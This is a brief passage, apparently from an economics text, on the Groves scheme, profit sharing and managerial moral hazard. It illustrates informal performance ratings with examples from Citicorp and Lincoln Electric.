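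*The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* answers part of this objection by modeling managers who dislike effort. These managers do care how capital is allocated, because more of it may let them reach the same result with less work. When outcomes involve no chance and headquarters maximizes profit before managers' pay is deducted, a reinterpreted Groves scheme still gives each manager a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do. Profit sharing, by contrast, may encourage managers to misreport so they can work less. The Groves result leaves out risk, which is what makes precision valuable.

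The evidence for Groves payments comes from theory and experiments, and Groves illustrates them with a model rather than a real company. Some firms estimate an employee's effect on others more informally. Gibbons reports that Citicorp based part of its currency traders' bonuses on salespeople's ratings of how the traders carried out clients' orders. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for paying workers by the piece, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. These ratings can take account of help whose effect cannot be isolated in profit figures. But a court cannot check the ratings, so employees have to trust the firm to rate them honestly, and the firm has to value its reputation enough to do so.
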